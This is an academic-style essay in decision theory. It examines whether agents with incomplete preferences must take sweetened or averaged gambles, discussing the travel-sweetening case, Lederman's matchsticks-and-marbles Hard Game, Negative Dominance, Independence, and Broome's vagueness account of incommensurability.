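Francis and Gustafsson direct Schoenfield's accusation at her own side, which they think makes a fetish of the overall ranking of outcomes when the agent really cares about money and fulfilment. They make the same charge against Negative Dominance, the principle that a preferred gamble must have some preferred prize.

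A critic can reply that the argument sets fulfilment lost on tails against fulfilment gained on heads, which is the kind of comparison between states that they distrust. But they would have to accept that comparison if fulfilment were the only thing at stake, so they need to explain why adding money to the choice would stop two equal amounts of fulfilment from offsetting each other. The argument would be easier to resist where an agent can't divide outcomes into separate respects, or where the respects affect each other's importance. For example, someone might have a preferential gap between two paintings without being able to say in what respects each is better.

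### Coin-flip indifference

Francis and Gustafsson's positive argument does not require measuring separate respects. They call an agent *coin-flip indifferent* between two outcomes if the agent is indifferent to swapping them between two equally probable states. This is Switch, stated as an attitude towards one pair of outcomes. A traveller who is coin-flip indifferent between *a* and *b* is indifferent between Y and Z, so by the earlier argument through Z, they must prefer X to Y.

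The earlier food poisoning example is an instance of a more general result, that coin-flip indifference is transitive. Given the Sure-Thing Principle and the transitivity of weak preference, an agent who is coin-flip indifferent between x and y, and between y and z, is also coin-flip indifferent between x and z. The proof uses the same three exchanges and needs a third state, so Francis and Gustafsson assume that heads and tails are not the only possibilities.

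In the holiday case, the food poisoning links the two trips because it is worse than both in every respect. Commensurable Coin-Flip Indifference is Francis and Gustafsson's name for the assumption that an agent is coin-flip indifferent between two outcomes linked in this way.

This is the premise a critic is most likely to reject, and one could complain that it assumes most of what the argument is meant to prove. Francis and Gustafsson answer that the premise applies only where preferences have no gaps, and the critics doubted reasoning from chances only where preferences are incomplete. Anyone who rejected the premise would have to give up such reasoning almost everywhere.

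Deferentialism shows what rejecting it involves. Let *c* be the food poisoning. A deferentialist traveller who is coin-flip indifferent between *a* and *c* must use utility functions on which *a* exceeds *c* by the same amount on heads and on tails. If the traveller is also coin-flip indifferent between *b* and *c*, the difference between *b* and *c* must be the same on heads and on tails too. The difference between *a* and *b* is then the same on both sides, so it cancels out and X has the higher expected utility. This rules out the calculation that permitted Y, in which Peru was 10 better than the Galápagos on heads and 10 worse on tails.

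So a deferentialist who permits Y must deny coin-flip indifference for at least one of the trips. If they deny it for the Peru trip, the traveller need not be indifferent between an act that gives Peru on heads and food poisoning on tails and an act that gives the reverse. This is hard to believe of someone who doesn't care how the coin lands. The traveller has no gap between Peru and food poisoning, and the informed-self argument gives no reason to treat the two acts differently.

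A critic who wants to keep the premise can reject one of the others. Allais's examples are a reason to doubt the Sure-Thing Principle, but they depend on the special appeal of certainty, and no act in the proof offers a certain outcome. The critic could instead deny transitivity, which Francis and Gustafsson admit may be less compelling for agents with incomplete preferences. They note that one of Gustafsson's own money-pump arguments for transitivity assumes complete preferences. A critic who denies transitivity can say that the traveller is indifferent at each of the three exchanges but not between the first act and the last, because only that comparison pairs the two trips in the same state.

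### Stochastic Dominance when outcomes have gaps

Ralf Bader defends X by a general principle in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening*. According to Doody, Bader's reply to the critics concerns which outcomes we should compare. The traveller who chooses X gets a trip they prefer to one that Y was equally likely to bring, though not to the one Y *would* have brought. If only the comparison with what Y would have brought mattered, the critics might be right.

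Stochastic Dominance makes this precise by comparing the acts' chances of reaching each level of outcome, but "level" has to be defined carefully. Francis and Gustafsson's wording compares, for each possible outcome of either act, how likely the two acts are to bring something at least as desirable. This works when the ordering of outcomes is complete, but when the ordering has gaps, it can recommend a terrible gamble.

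Suppose the traveller prefers a grand tour of the Galápagos and Peru to either trip alone. One act gives an even chance of the grand tour or the food poisoning, and the other gives an even chance of one single trip or the other.

| At least as desirable as | Grand tour or food poisoning | Galápagos or Peru |
|---|---|---|
| Grand tour | ½ | 0 |
| Galápagos trip | ½ | ½ |
| Peru trip | ½ | ½ |
| Food poisoning | 1 | 1 |

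The first act has at least as high a chance in every row and a higher chance in the top one, so the principle as worded requires the traveller to prefer it. But if the grand tour is only slightly better than a single trip, nobody should risk food poisoning for it. The test goes wrong because neither single trip counts as at least as good as the other.

One can repair it by also comparing the chances of getting an outcome from certain groups. A group counts if, for each outcome in it, it also contains every outcome at least as desirable. The grand tour and the two single trips form such a group. The first act has only an even chance of bringing one of these three trips, while the second is certain to bring one, so the first no longer dominates.

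X still dominates Y on the repaired test. Each outcome of Y has an equally likely counterpart under X, the same trip with the sweetening added. If Y's outcome belongs to one of these groups, its counterpart does too, so X is always at least as likely as Y to give an outcome in that group. The argument from coin-flip indifference is also unaffected, since it doesn't use any general version of Stochastic Dominance.

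### What each side must give up

Doody shows that no theory that allows preference gaps can satisfy all of the following:

- Neutrality, which requires indifference between acts that give the same chances of the same outcomes;
- Dominance;
- the rule that an agent who prefers one act to a second, and is indifferent between the second and a third, prefers the first to the third;
- the Never Worse Principle, on which a preference for one act over another is not required if the other's outcome is not worse in any state.

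By the earlier argument through Z, the first three principles together require a preference for X over Y. This contradicts the last principle, under which no such preference is required. But Doody thinks this result is of limited interest, because anyone who finds Neutrality attractive already has a reason to reject the Never Worse Principle, and vice versa. He therefore looks for weaker principles that each side might accept.

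According to **Never Worse, Likely Better**, an agent is not required to prefer one act to a second if the second act's outcome is not worse in any state and is more than 50% likely to be better.

Under **Orthogonal Equipoise**, an agent should be indifferent between two acts if there is no gap between their outcomes in any state and each act's probability-weighted advantages equal the other's.

Unlike Neutrality, Orthogonal Equipoise compares differences between outcomes in the same state. Suppose that, on the toss of a fair coin, one act gives the Galápagos trip on heads and nothing on tails, and another does the reverse. Each act has the same advantage over the other on one side of the coin, so the agent should be indifferent between them.

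Doody derives indifference between Y and Z from this by way of an act that gives both trips on heads and nothing on tails.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Y | *b* | *a* |
| Both or nothing | *a* and *b* | Nothing |
| Z | *a* | *b* |

The middle act gains *a* on heads and loses *a* on tails compared with Y, and gains *b* on heads and loses *b* on tails compared with Z. If the traveller values each trip independently of the other, the gain and loss cancel in each comparison, so the middle act is as desirable as Y and as desirable as Z. By transitivity, Y and Z are then equally desirable. Neither step compares outcomes that have a gap between them.

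Doody then adds a die roll to the case and sets the sweetening in X at $20 in cash. The traveller can either pay $2.50 to get X for certain or roll the die, getting Y on a 1 and X at no charge on any other number. Two intermediate acts connect these options. One gives Y plus $17, and the other gives Y plus a $20.25 prize that is paid unless the die lands on 1.

| | Heads, die on 1 | Heads, die on 2–6 | Tails, die on 1 | Tails, die on 2–6 |
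|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for X | *a* + $17.50 | *a* + $17.50 | *b* + $17.50 | *b* + $17.50 |
| Y with $17 | *b* + $17 | *b* + $17 | *a* + $17 | *a* + $17 |
| Y with a prize | *b* | *b* + $20.25 | *a* | *a* + $20.25 |
| Let the die decide | *b* | *a* + $20 | *a* | *b* + $20 |

The traveller should prefer each act in the table to the one below it:

- Paying for X gives the same chances of the same trips as Y with $17, and 50 cents more. The argument about both trips or nothing therefore applies, with $17 added to every outcome.
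- The prize is worth five-sixths of $20.25, which is just under $16.88, to someone who values money at a constant rate. Orthogonal Equipoise makes it equivalent to that sum in cash, so $17 is better.
- If the die lands on 1, the last two acts bring the same trip. Otherwise they swap the trips between heads and tails, and the act with the prize gives 25 cents more.

By transitivity, the traveller should prefer paying for X to letting the die decide. But if the die lands on anything except 1, letting it decide gives the same trip and saves $2.50. If it lands on 1, the traveller has a preferential gap between the two results. Letting the die decide therefore never gives a worse result and has a five-in-six chance of giving a better one, so by the first of Doody's weaker principles, the traveller is not required to prefer paying.

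The two options give the same chances of the same trips. Paying leaves the traveller with $17.50, while the die gives $20 five times in six, or about $16.67 on average. Every coherent completion that values money in this way therefore ranks paying higher, even though paying can't turn out to be preferable and will probably turn out to be worse.

Doody thinks that people who judge acts by their chances must reject Never Worse, Likely Better, and that they owe an explanation of why it seems right. They can compare the case to insurance. Paying $2.50 protects the traveller against a one-in-six chance of losing $20, an average loss of about $3.33. People who buy insurance also expect that they probably won't need it. But someone whose house burns down is clearly glad to have insured it. If the die lands on 1, the traveller who paid has an extra $17.50 but also a different trip, and the gap between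 the trips keeps the extra money from making the outcome clearly better. The principle is plausible because such gaps seem harmless when the other states favour one act, but here $17.50 is at stake in each state with a gap.

Doody thinks that those who compare acts state by state should reject transitivity instead. They can then accept all three preferences in the table without also preferring paying for X to the die. The drawback is that the traveller would give up a small sum to move from each act to the one above it, starting with the die and ending with paying for X. If they have no preference between those two acts, they may then swap back to the die and begin again.

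## Agreement when no possible prize is better

A traveller who chooses X has a chance of a prize they prefer to one of Y's. They prefer *a+* to *a*, although the two trips come on opposite sides of the coin. Lederman describes a choice without even this advantage. Mira, the collector with five matchsticks and five marbles, can keep what she has or accept a coin flip:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
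| Matchsticks | +4 | −2 |
| Marbles | −2 | +4 |

Lederman calls this flip the Hard Game. Mira has a preference gap between keeping what she has, (0,0), and each of the flip's prizes, (4,−2) and (−2,4). But if a matchstick is worth v to her and a marble is worth w, the expected utility of the flip is

½(4v − 2w) + ½(−2v + 4w) = v + w.

Both values are positive, so every completion of this kind ranks the flip above (0,0). On average the flip brings one extra matchstick and one extra marble, which Mira would gladly accept. The prize on heads makes the flip worth taking in completions where matchsticks matter much more to her, and the prize on tails does so in completions where marbles matter much more.

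The exchange rate between the two items can have limits. Mira would happily trade a matchstick for a hundred marbles, which excludes completions that value a matchstick at more than a hundred marbles. Both gaps remain as long as some completions value a matchstick at less than half a marble and others value it at more than two.

### Why the arguments for X do not carry over

The argument for X relied on a third act, Z, which swapped Y's trips between heads and tails so that X had a better outcome than Z on both sides. Swapping the flip's prizes doesn't help, because Mira still has a gap between (0,0) and the prize on each side. Stochastic Dominance doesn't favour the flip either, because keeping her collection is certain to bring Mira something at least as desirable as (0,0), and the flip has no chance of doing so.

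Rabinowicz's ordinal distances don't settle whether Mira must take the flip either. Suppose a completion ranks (4,−2) first, (0,0) second and (−2,4) third. Mira would then gain on heads and lose on tails, but neither interval lies inside the other, so the ranking alone doesn't show whether the gain or the loss is larger. The completions agree about the flip only because they measure how much each item is worth. Someone can therefore accept all of Rabinowicz's arguments for X and still think Mira may keep what she has.

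Those who permit Y because no state gives X a better outcome must also permit Mira to refuse the flip. But Lederman's example creates a new difficulty for them, which involves two simpler bets:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Matchstick bet | (−4, 0) | (4, 0) |
| Marble bet | (0, −2) | (0, 4) |

On average, the matchstick bet leaves Mira with no gain or loss, and the marble bet gains her one marble. She values each item at a constant rate and neither likes nor dislikes risk, so she should prefer the marble bet. Yet on heads, the marble bet leaves her with four more matchsticks and two fewer marbles than the matchstick bet would, the same difference she couldn't weigh before. On tails, it leaves her with four more marbles and four fewer matchsticks, a worse exchange than another she couldn't weigh. Hare's Recognition principle therefore lets her take the matchstick bet, even though she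 can rank the prizes within each bet.

Even more strangely, deferentialism, which can use a different utility function in each state, lets Mira turn down a coin flip in which she gains a hundred matchsticks on heads and loses one on tails. If the utilities of a matchstick and a marble must add up to 1, a matchstick can be worth 0.001 on heads and 0.999 on tails. The flip then has an expected utility of ½(0.1) − ½(0.999), or about −0.45.

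### Negative Dominance

Lederman thinks Mira's refusal has better support from a principle that ignores states.

**Negative Dominance**: an agent prefers one gamble to another only if they prefer some prize of the first to some prize of the second.

This principle allows a preference for X, because the traveller prefers *a+* to *a*. It also allows Mira to prefer the marble bet, because she would rather gain four marbles than lose four matchsticks. But it rules out a preference for the Hard Game.

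The principle applies only to agents who value a gamble solely for its prizes. Someone who enjoys coin flips, or is relieved when a coin spares them a decision, could prefer the flip for its own sake. Mira cares only about the prizes, so if she prefers neither prize to what she has, it is hard to see what could explain a preference for the flip.

Negative Dominance is also uncontroversial for complete preferences. If an agent with no gaps prefers no prize of one gamble to any prize of another, then she finds every prize of the second at least as desirable as every prize of the first. No plausible theory would require her to prefer the first gamble. But Complementary Dominance is just as uncontroversial for complete preferences and faces problems once there are gaps, so this isn't enough to establish Negative Dominance for Mira.

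Lederman's other argument is more persuasive. Imagine that Mira can keep her collection or make either of the two trades. She has no preference among the three options, so presumably she may choose any of them. Before she chooses, someone withdraws the offer and instead lets her either keep her collection or flip a coin to decide which trade she makes. It would be bizarre if she now had to flip the coin, when she could have refused both trades a moment earlier.

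Levi's rule avoids this reversal by forbidding Mira to refuse both trades in the three-way choice. Anyone who already agrees with Levi about that has no reason to be surprised by the requirement to take the flip.

### How Independence leads to the flip

One might suspect that the flip seems attractive only because its average doesn't reflect what Mira will actually get. The Hard Game has the same average as a game in which she gains four of each item on heads and loses two of each on tails, but in the Hard Game she always gives up some of one item to get more of the other. Lederman therefore looks for an argument for the preference that never averages over both items at once.

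Under **Unidimensional Expectations**, a risk-neutral agent who values each item at a constant rate is indifferent between a gamble whose prizes differ in only one item and getting the average of those prizes for certain.

This is close to a definition of what it means to value items at a constant rate without caring about risk. The other premise is Independence, the axiom that mixing two gambles with the same chance of a third preserves the preference between them. The proof uses a fair four-sided die:

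| Die lands on | Die Roll | Improved Die Roll |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
| 2 | (−4, 0) | (−4, 4) |
| 3 | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| 4 | (0, −4) | (4, −4) |

1. By Unidimensional Expectations, Mira is indifferent between (0,0) and an even chance of gaining or losing four matchsticks. The same goes for an even chance of gaining or losing four marbles.
2. The Die Roll is an equal mixture of these two gambles, so by Independence she is indifferent between it and (0,0).
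3. The Improved Die Roll adds four marbles if the die lands on 2 and four matchsticks if it lands on 4. She therefore prefers it to the Die Roll, and so to (0,0).
4. The results for 2 and 3 both bring four marbles, and on average they cost two matchsticks. By Unidimensional Expectations, an even chance of these two results is exactly as desirable to her as (−2,4). Likewise, an even chance of the results for 1 and 4 is exactly as desirable as (4,−2).
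5. By Independence, she is indifferent between the Improved Die Roll and an even chance of (−2,4) and (4,−2), which is the Hard Game. So she prefers the Hard Game to (0,0).

The proof assumes only that Mira always welcomes more matchsticks or more marbles. It doesn't depend on how the two compare in value, or on a matchstick being worth the same to her however many marbles she has.

*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023) shows that much weaker assumptions about single-item gambles produce the same conflict. These assumptions allow Mira to be averse to risk, or to care less about her tenth marble than her fourth. They require only that she is indifferent between taking and declining a gamble on a given number of matchsticks at some probability of gaining rather than losing them, that the same holds for marbles, and that she finds each single-item gamble as desirable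 as some fixed amount between its best and worst prizes.

The conflict requires a particular pattern of gaps. Mira prefers the bundle (1,1), which lies halfway between the two trades, to (0,0), but she has a gap between (0,0) and each trade. One could avoid the conflict by denying that such preferences are permissible. But someone who can't decide whether four matchsticks are worth two marbles can hardly be expected to know whether four marbles are worth two matchsticks.

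The proof also explains why the completions agree. The earlier completion on which losing an item matters three times as much as gaining one would rank keeping the collection above the flip. It preserves all of Mira's preferences between bundles, but not all her preferences between gambles. She is indifferent between (0,0) and an even chance of gaining or losing four matchsticks, while this completion gives that gamble a utility of ½(4 − 12) = −4.

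Mira's attitudes to single-item gambles exclude this completion. Lederman proves that if a set of utility functions represents her preferences, those attitudes leave only functions of the form vx + wy, plus a constant. For example, a matchstick can't be worth more to her the more marbles she has, because losing enough matchsticks would then make extra marbles unwelcome, and she always wants more marbles. If Mira satisfies Independence, however, the die argument already shows that she prefers the flip, and the completions add nothing to that argument.

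### Explaining the preference by separate respects

Francis and Gustafsson accept that an agent can prefer a gamble without preferring any of its prizes. Francis and Gustafsson give an example in which someone has a job offer and must choose between a fixed package and a coin flip between two others:

| | Salary | Holiday |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed package | $160,000 | 35 days |
| Flip, on heads | $100,000 | 55 days |
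| Flip, on tails | $200,000 | 5 days |
| Average of the flip | $150,000 | 30 days |

Someone who values money and holiday at constant rates should presumably prefer the fixed package to the flip, since it beats the flip's average by $10,000 and five days. They may still have a gap between the fixed package and each of the other two, since one offers more holiday and the other more money. Their preference for the fixed package over the flip would then violate Negative Dominance, but it is easy to explain. The fixed package offers more money and more holiday than the flip does on average, and the person cares about nothing else.

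The same explanation works for Mira. The Hard Game improves her prospects for both matchsticks and marbles. Insisting that she also have an overall preference for one of the prizes would be the fetish for overall rankings that Francis and Gustafsson object to.

The job example is probably appealing partly because of features that its assumptions exclude. Most people dislike gambling with their salary, and most would find five days' holiday much too short, so the fixed package also looks like the safe and balanced choice. In Mira's case, the gamble has the better average, and both its prizes are lopsided. The argument from separate respects is equally strong in both cases, but the intuitive verdict is much clearer for the job.

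Another of their examples doesn't rely on the appeal of a safe option, because the better option is a gamble. It uses Gustafsson's theory that a higher quality of life makes an outcome better, but a large enough difference in population size makes two outcomes incommensurable. The choice is between a certain outcome and a gamble with an even chance of a much smaller or a much larger population, both with a higher quality of life. If the expected population is the same, the gamble is better because it guarantees a higher quality of life. Yet neither of its possible outcomes is better than the certain one.

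In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman objects that this approach makes Mira care about a feature of the gamble as a whole, its average gain of one matchstick and one marble, which she will never receive. Schoenfield accused defenders of X of making a fetish of expected value. Lederman thinks this charge fits Mira's case better than Hare's case, where Stochastic Dominance supports the choice without any averages.

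The reply from separate respects seems strong if Mira cares about matchsticks and marbles separately. She accepts averages when only matchsticks are at stake, and adding marbles to the gamble gives her no obvious reason to ignore averages. But she accepts averages of matchsticks because they measure how much better one prize is than another. In the Hard Game, she has to count an advantage in matchsticks on heads and an advantage in marbles on tails, though she can't say whether either prize is an improvement. Someone who thinks that only whole prizes can justify a preference will not be persuaded by the fact that each item does well on average.

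### Prospects for two people

People have an interest in their own prospects, as matchsticks do not. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, derive a similar conflict from this without using Independence. Suppose that an artist's life and a banker's life are incommensurable, and that a coin flip decides the careers of two people, Ann and Ben:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Different careers | Ann an artist, Ben a banker | Ann a banker, Ben an artist |
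| Same career | Both artists, Ann's life slightly improved | Both bankers |

Ben has an even chance of each life under both lotteries. So does Ann, except that her life as an artist is better under the same-career lottery. The same-career lottery is therefore better for Ann and just as good for Ben. Economists call the idea that such a lottery is better overall *ex ante Pareto* because it compares people's prospects before anyone knows the result. Tarsney and colleagues use a weak version of this principle.

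**Personal Good** is the principle that, when two lotteries give each person the same chance of existing, one is better than the other if it gives everyone at least as high a chance of reaching each level of life and gives someone a higher chance of reaching some level.

However, neither outcome of the same-career lottery seems better than either outcome of the other lottery. An outcome with two artists differs from one with an artist and a banker in only one person's career, and the two careers are incommensurable. A small improvement to Ann's life doesn't change this. The same reasoning applies to an outcome with two bankers, so Negative Dominance implies that the same-career lottery is not better.

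We can't conclude that two artists, one with a slightly improved life, are better than an artist and a banker just because the outcome is better for Ann and not worse for Ben. A rule that ignored incommensurable differences in this way would lead to circular rankings. With three people in place of three states, it produces the same circle as the traveller's rule of preferring an act if it is better in one state and not worse in the others.

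Completions agree in this case too. If an outcome's value is the sum of how good the two lives are, the same-career lottery ranks higher by half the value of Ann's improvement, however the completion ranks artists relative to bankers. Unlike in Mira's case, we can explain the verdict by pointing to a person who has better prospects. Lederman thinks this explanation has less appeal for matchsticks and marbles, because it is harder to believe that the "interests" of a dimension of value should count in the same way as a person's.

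Tarsney and colleagues think that believers in incommensurability would most naturally give up Negative Dominance, and they suggest a weaker replacement.

Supervaluational Negative Dominance is the principle that one lottery is better than another only if every admissible completion ranks some outcome of the first above some outcome of the second.

The outcome that ranks above an artist and a banker can differ between completions. It is two artists if the completion ranks artists at least as high as bankers, and two bankers if it ranks bankers higher. The Hard Game passes a similar test for preference, because in every completion at least one of Mira's trades has positive utility. The weaker principle therefore allows a preference for the flip. It is also easy to confuse with Negative Dominance, which can explain why Negative Dominance seemed right.

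The replacement is most attractive if a gap means that it is indeterminate which outcome is better. It can then be determinate that one of Mira's trades would improve her collection, even though it is indeterminate which. Lederman finds a preference based on this much easier to accept. But those who think that neither trade is better, and that there is nothing left to determine, can't give this explanation. Rabinowicz understands parity in this way.

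The other option is to give up Personal Good. Egalitarians may do so because the principle ignores how equal people's lives turn out to be. One can also doubt that a prospect benefits anyone beyond the life it leads to. Neither reason is specific to incommensurability.

Tarsney and colleagues also show that Personal Good conflicts with Negative Dominance when population size has no upper limit, even if all lives are comparable. In the first possible outcome of their example lottery, one person exists and has a bad life. In the second, that person has a good life and two more people have bad ones. In the third, those three people have good lives and four more have bad ones, and so on. Everyone who exists has a two-in-three chance of a good life, but every outcome contains one more bad life than good. A second lottery swaps the good and bad lives, which gives everyone worse prospects but ensures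 one more good life than bad. Personal Good favours the first lottery, but on a view that adds up welfare, every outcome of the second is better than any outcome of the first. At least one of the principles therefore needs some restriction whether or not there are gaps, which weakens any argument against gaps that assumes both.

### Giving up Independence

Someone can keep both Negative Dominance and Mira's preferences by rejecting Independence. The usual representation by sets of utility functions is then no longer available, so Lederman develops an alternative based on a more limited rule about averages.

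**Good Expectations** is the principle that an agent is indifferent between a gamble and getting its average prize for certain if, for any two prizes in the gamble, the agent weakly prefers one to the other. This assumes that the agent values the items at a constant rate and is risk-neutral.

The rule covers the Easy Game, in which Mira gains four of each item on heads and loses two of each on tails. She prefers the prize on heads, so the game is as desirable to her as (1,1), and she should play. The rule doesn't cover the Hard Game, because she has a gap between its two prizes.

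Lederman proves that Good Expectations is consistent with both Stochastic Dominance and Negative Dominance, even if Mira has a gap wherever one bundle contains more matchsticks and the other more marbles. On the resulting theory, the traveller must still choose X, but Mira may refuse the flip. X and the flip both have higher expected utility in every coherent completion, yet only X is preferable, so agreement among completions does not guarantee that an act is preferable.

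The main drawback is having to reject a step of the die argument. Lederman thinks it more plausible to reject the last step than the indifference between the Die Roll and (0,0). Both fail in the theory used in the consistency proof, however, and whether one can keep the indifference is still an open question.

Rejecting only the last step has an odd consequence. Adding a second coin toss, which either doubles or cancels whatever Mira loses in her trade, turns the Hard Game into the Improved Die Roll. Once the first coin lands and she knows which trade she is making, she doesn't care whether anyone tosses the second, because it affects only one item and leaves her average loss unchanged. Yet beforehand she prefers the game to keeping her collection if it includes the second toss, but not otherwise, even though she knows she won't care about that toss once the first coin lands.

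A defender of Negative Dominance has to maintain that the gaps in Mira's preferences force her to violate Independence even though she is neutral about risk. Allais's examples don't help to explain why they would. The examples suggest that people may give extra weight to certainty, but most theories that allow such weight also allow people to be neutral about risk and obey Independence. Lederman admits to having no explanation.

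Rejecting Independence also does not resolve the conflict about the two careers, because Independence is not a premise of that argument. A defender of Negative Dominance who thinks lives can be incommensurable has to give up Personal Good as well.

### Whether preferences must be complete

The remaining response treats the conflict as evidence against gaps. If Mira's preferences were complete, she could satisfy Independence, Unidimensional Expectations and Negative Dominance together, because whatever constant values she gave the two items, she would prefer at least one of the trades to what she has. In *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, a later version of their paper on the two careers, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears present their result as an argument against many forms of incompleteness in moral and prudential value.

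To complete her preferences, Mira must form a preference, or become indifferent, without any apparent reason. Suppose she knows that trading two matchsticks for four marbles would be neither better nor worse for her than keeping the matchsticks, nor exactly as good. If someone advises her to rank the options anyway, she can reply that there is no ranking for her preferences to match. Completeness also differs from familiar requirements of coherence. A person can resolve a contradiction in their beliefs by giving one up, but Mira can't fill a gap in her preferences that way. For these reasons, Lederman thinks that the conflict should make us much more confident that preferences must be complete only if it makes us more confident that betterness is complete.

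Lederman doubts that it is strong evidence even of that. Friendship and happiness make a life better, but a gamble offers only a chance of them, so "better" may express one relation between lives and another between gambles. Lederman draws a comparison with money, where it is easy to say which of two bundles of dollar bills is worth more and harder to say which of two casino bets is, but difficulty comparing the bets gives us no reason to doubt how we count the bills. Tarsney and colleagues acknowledge a similar worry, that principles about lotteries seem the wrong way to find out whether an artist's life is better than a banker's.

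This defence of gaps is harder to combine with Rabinowicz's analysis, which defines betterness for both outcomes and acts by what one ought to prefer. Each of his permissible orderings ranks bundles and gambles together. If no permissible ordering could satisfy all the principles while leaving Mira's trades unranked, permissible gaps could not make the trades incommensurable. The trades could still be on a par, because complete orderings that favour one trade satisfy all the principles, and so do complete orderings that favour the other.

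## Whether agreement among completions amounts to betterness

With a fair coin, every coherent completion ranks X above Y. But every completion also implies that one of the two plain trips is better or that they are equally good, because a complete ordering leaves no other possibility. If the trips are incommensurable, this second implication is false, so a claim about value can be false even though every completion implies it. Whether the agreement about X and Y is more trustworthy depends on what a completion represents.

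| What a completion represents | What agreement on X over Y shows |
|---|---|
| Preferences that it is permissible to hold | X is better, by definition |
| One precise meaning of the vague word "better" | X is definitely better |
| One way of filling gaps in the facts about value | One ought to choose X, if a further principle is true |
| The facts about value with one relation left out | Nothing by itself, though it may be evidence |

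### Preferences that it is permissible to hold

For Rabinowicz, a completion is a set of preferences that a well-informed person may have. He defines the better item as the one that every permissible ordering ranks higher, so if they all rank X above Y, X is better by definition. His definition is also consistent with the agreement about the plain trips, *a* and *b*. Every complete ordering contains some preference or indifference between them, but which one varies, so neither trip is better and they are not equally good.

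The whole argument therefore depends on which orderings are permissible. Rabinowicz can't exclude an ordering that ranks Y first on the ground that X is better, because he explains betterness by permissibility. John Broome argues similarly in Andersson and Herlitz's collection that someone who defines betterness by permissible preferences can't say that circular preferences are impermissible because betterness is never circular. Rabinowicz can answer that circular preferences are impossible if preferring means favouring more. But a person can favour Y more than X without contradiction, so Rabinowicz needs Switch or the argument from ordinal distance to show that this would be a mistake.

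One permissible ordering that lacks the preference for X would refute the conclusion. Rejecting Rabinowicz's definition would only weaken the conclusion. Suppose people ought to prefer things because they are better, and not the other way round. If every permissible ordering ranked X above Y, people would still be required to prefer X, and the natural explanation would be that X is better. The agreement would then be strong evidence that X is better, even though it would not be what makes X better.

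### Ways of making "better" precise

Broome thinks that incommensurability is a kind of vagueness. Imagine that a travel agency could sell the Galápagos trip at any price from almost nothing to a fortune, and compare it at each price with the Peru trip at its usual price. At the lowest prices the Galápagos trip is definitely better, and at the highest it is definitely worse. There are two views about the prices in between:

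- At some of them, neither trip is better and the two are not equally good, and all of this is definitely so. Broome calls this *hard incommensurateness*.
- At all of them, the question of which trip is better has no definite answer, just as there may be no definite answer to whether a certain purple is redder than a certain orange. Broome calls this *soft incommensurateness*, and he argues that betterness has only this kind.

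He reasons about vague words using *supervaluation*, a theory that the philosopher Kit Fine set out in 1975. A *sharpening* of a vague word is a precise meaning that one could give it while respecting the clear cases. A statement is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening. For example, a man with very little hair may be neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald. But he is definitely either bald or not bald, because on every sharpening, "bald" either applies to him or doesn't.

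On this view, the completions of the traveller's four trips are sharpenings of "better". Three of them are enough to show the pattern:

| Sharpening | X does better on heads | X does better on tails | X does better on heads or on tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Galápagos trips first | True | False | True |
| Both Peru trips first | False | True | True |
| Both sweetened trips first | True | True | True |

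The last column is also true on all the other sharpenings, because X has the better outcome on at least one side of the coin in every complete ordering. So it is definitely true that X does better on heads or on tails, although it is not definitely true that X does better on heads, nor that X does better on tails.

This gives a new reply to the objection that no state gives X a better outcome. The critics' principle, Complementary Dominance, is true on every sharpening, because it follows from Dominance for any complete ordering. But it does not apply to X and Y, because on every sharpening X has a better outcome in at least one state. The critics would need a stronger principle, on which an act is definitely better only if its outcome is definitely better in some particular state. That principle is much less obvious. If Dominance and Switch hold on every sharpening, X is a counterexample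 to it, because the argument through Z then shows that X is better than Y on every sharpening.

The argument requires "better" to keep one meaning throughout. Deferentialism permits Y by ranking Peru first on heads and the Galápagos first on tails. On the vagueness view, this amounts to using "better" in two senses within one calculation. Ruth Chang, who rejects the vagueness view, similarly describes switching sharpenings between choices as equivocation.

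The drawback of this reply is that it changes the original case. Rabinowicz stipulates that *a+* is not better than *b*, whereas Broome can say only that it is not *definitely* better. If some pairs of trips are incommensurable in the hard sense, no sharpening ranks them against each other or makes them equally good, so the argument lacks the complete orderings it needs.

### Whether the gaps are vague

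In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on incommensurable values, one argument for the vagueness view is economy. "Better" is surely vague in some cases, so if vagueness can also explain the puzzling comparisons, we don't need anything more mysterious.

Broome used to rely on his *collapsing principle*: if x is definitely not better than y, but it is not definite that y is not better than x, then y is definitely better than x. Since y has the higher standing of the two, it seems odd to deny that it is better. The principle implies that a range of hard incommensurateness can't have blurred edges. If the edges were blurred, then at one of them the Galápagos trip would definitely not be worse than the Peru trip and might be better, so the principle would make the Galápagos trip definitely better and remove the blur.

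Luke Elson found a counterexample. Suppose a traveller wants only to visit a large country, and is indifferent among large countries and among the rest. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is then definitely not better than France, and it is not definitely false that France is better than Ireland. But France isn't definitely better, because the two tie on any sharpening of "large" that excludes France. Broome accepts the counterexample but still thinks the principle may hold for more ordinary properties.

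Broome's main argument now concerns a student in occupied France, described by Jean-Paul Sartre, who had to choose between looking after his mother and trying to join the Free French Forces in Britain. In Broome's version, the student can leave by a fairly safe route, but he stays. By the next day that route has closed, and he leaves by a more dangerous one. Each choice looks permissible on its own, but he has ended up with a worse journey than he could have had.

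Under supervaluation, the student definitely made a wrong choice, although there is usually no answer to which one it was. On any sharpening where the safer journey was not better than staying, staying was better than the dangerous journey. So on every sharpening, he chose the worse option on one of the two days. Broome argues that hard incommensurateness can't reliably support this verdict. Rabinowicz could say that no permissible ordering supports both choices, but the student may have changed his preferences overnight, and changing them after some thought isn't generally irrational.

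In her chapter of Andersson and Herlitz, Chang treats the same pattern as evidence against vagueness. Someone might turn down a career in banking for one in interior design, then give up design for the same banking career without the annual bonus. Chang calls this "normative leakage" and thinks it can be perfectly rational. In her view, people facing hard choices may change the direction of their lives, even at some loss. The vagueness view implies that anyone who does so has made a mistake somewhere.

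Broome softens this implication by allowing permissibility to come in degrees. If the safer journey was very nearly better than staying, most of the fault lies in the first choice, and the student may reasonably try to undo it on the second day. But the claim that the student must have done something wrong is still strong, since he may simply have changed his mind. So the student's case gives the vagueness view less support than Broome suggests.

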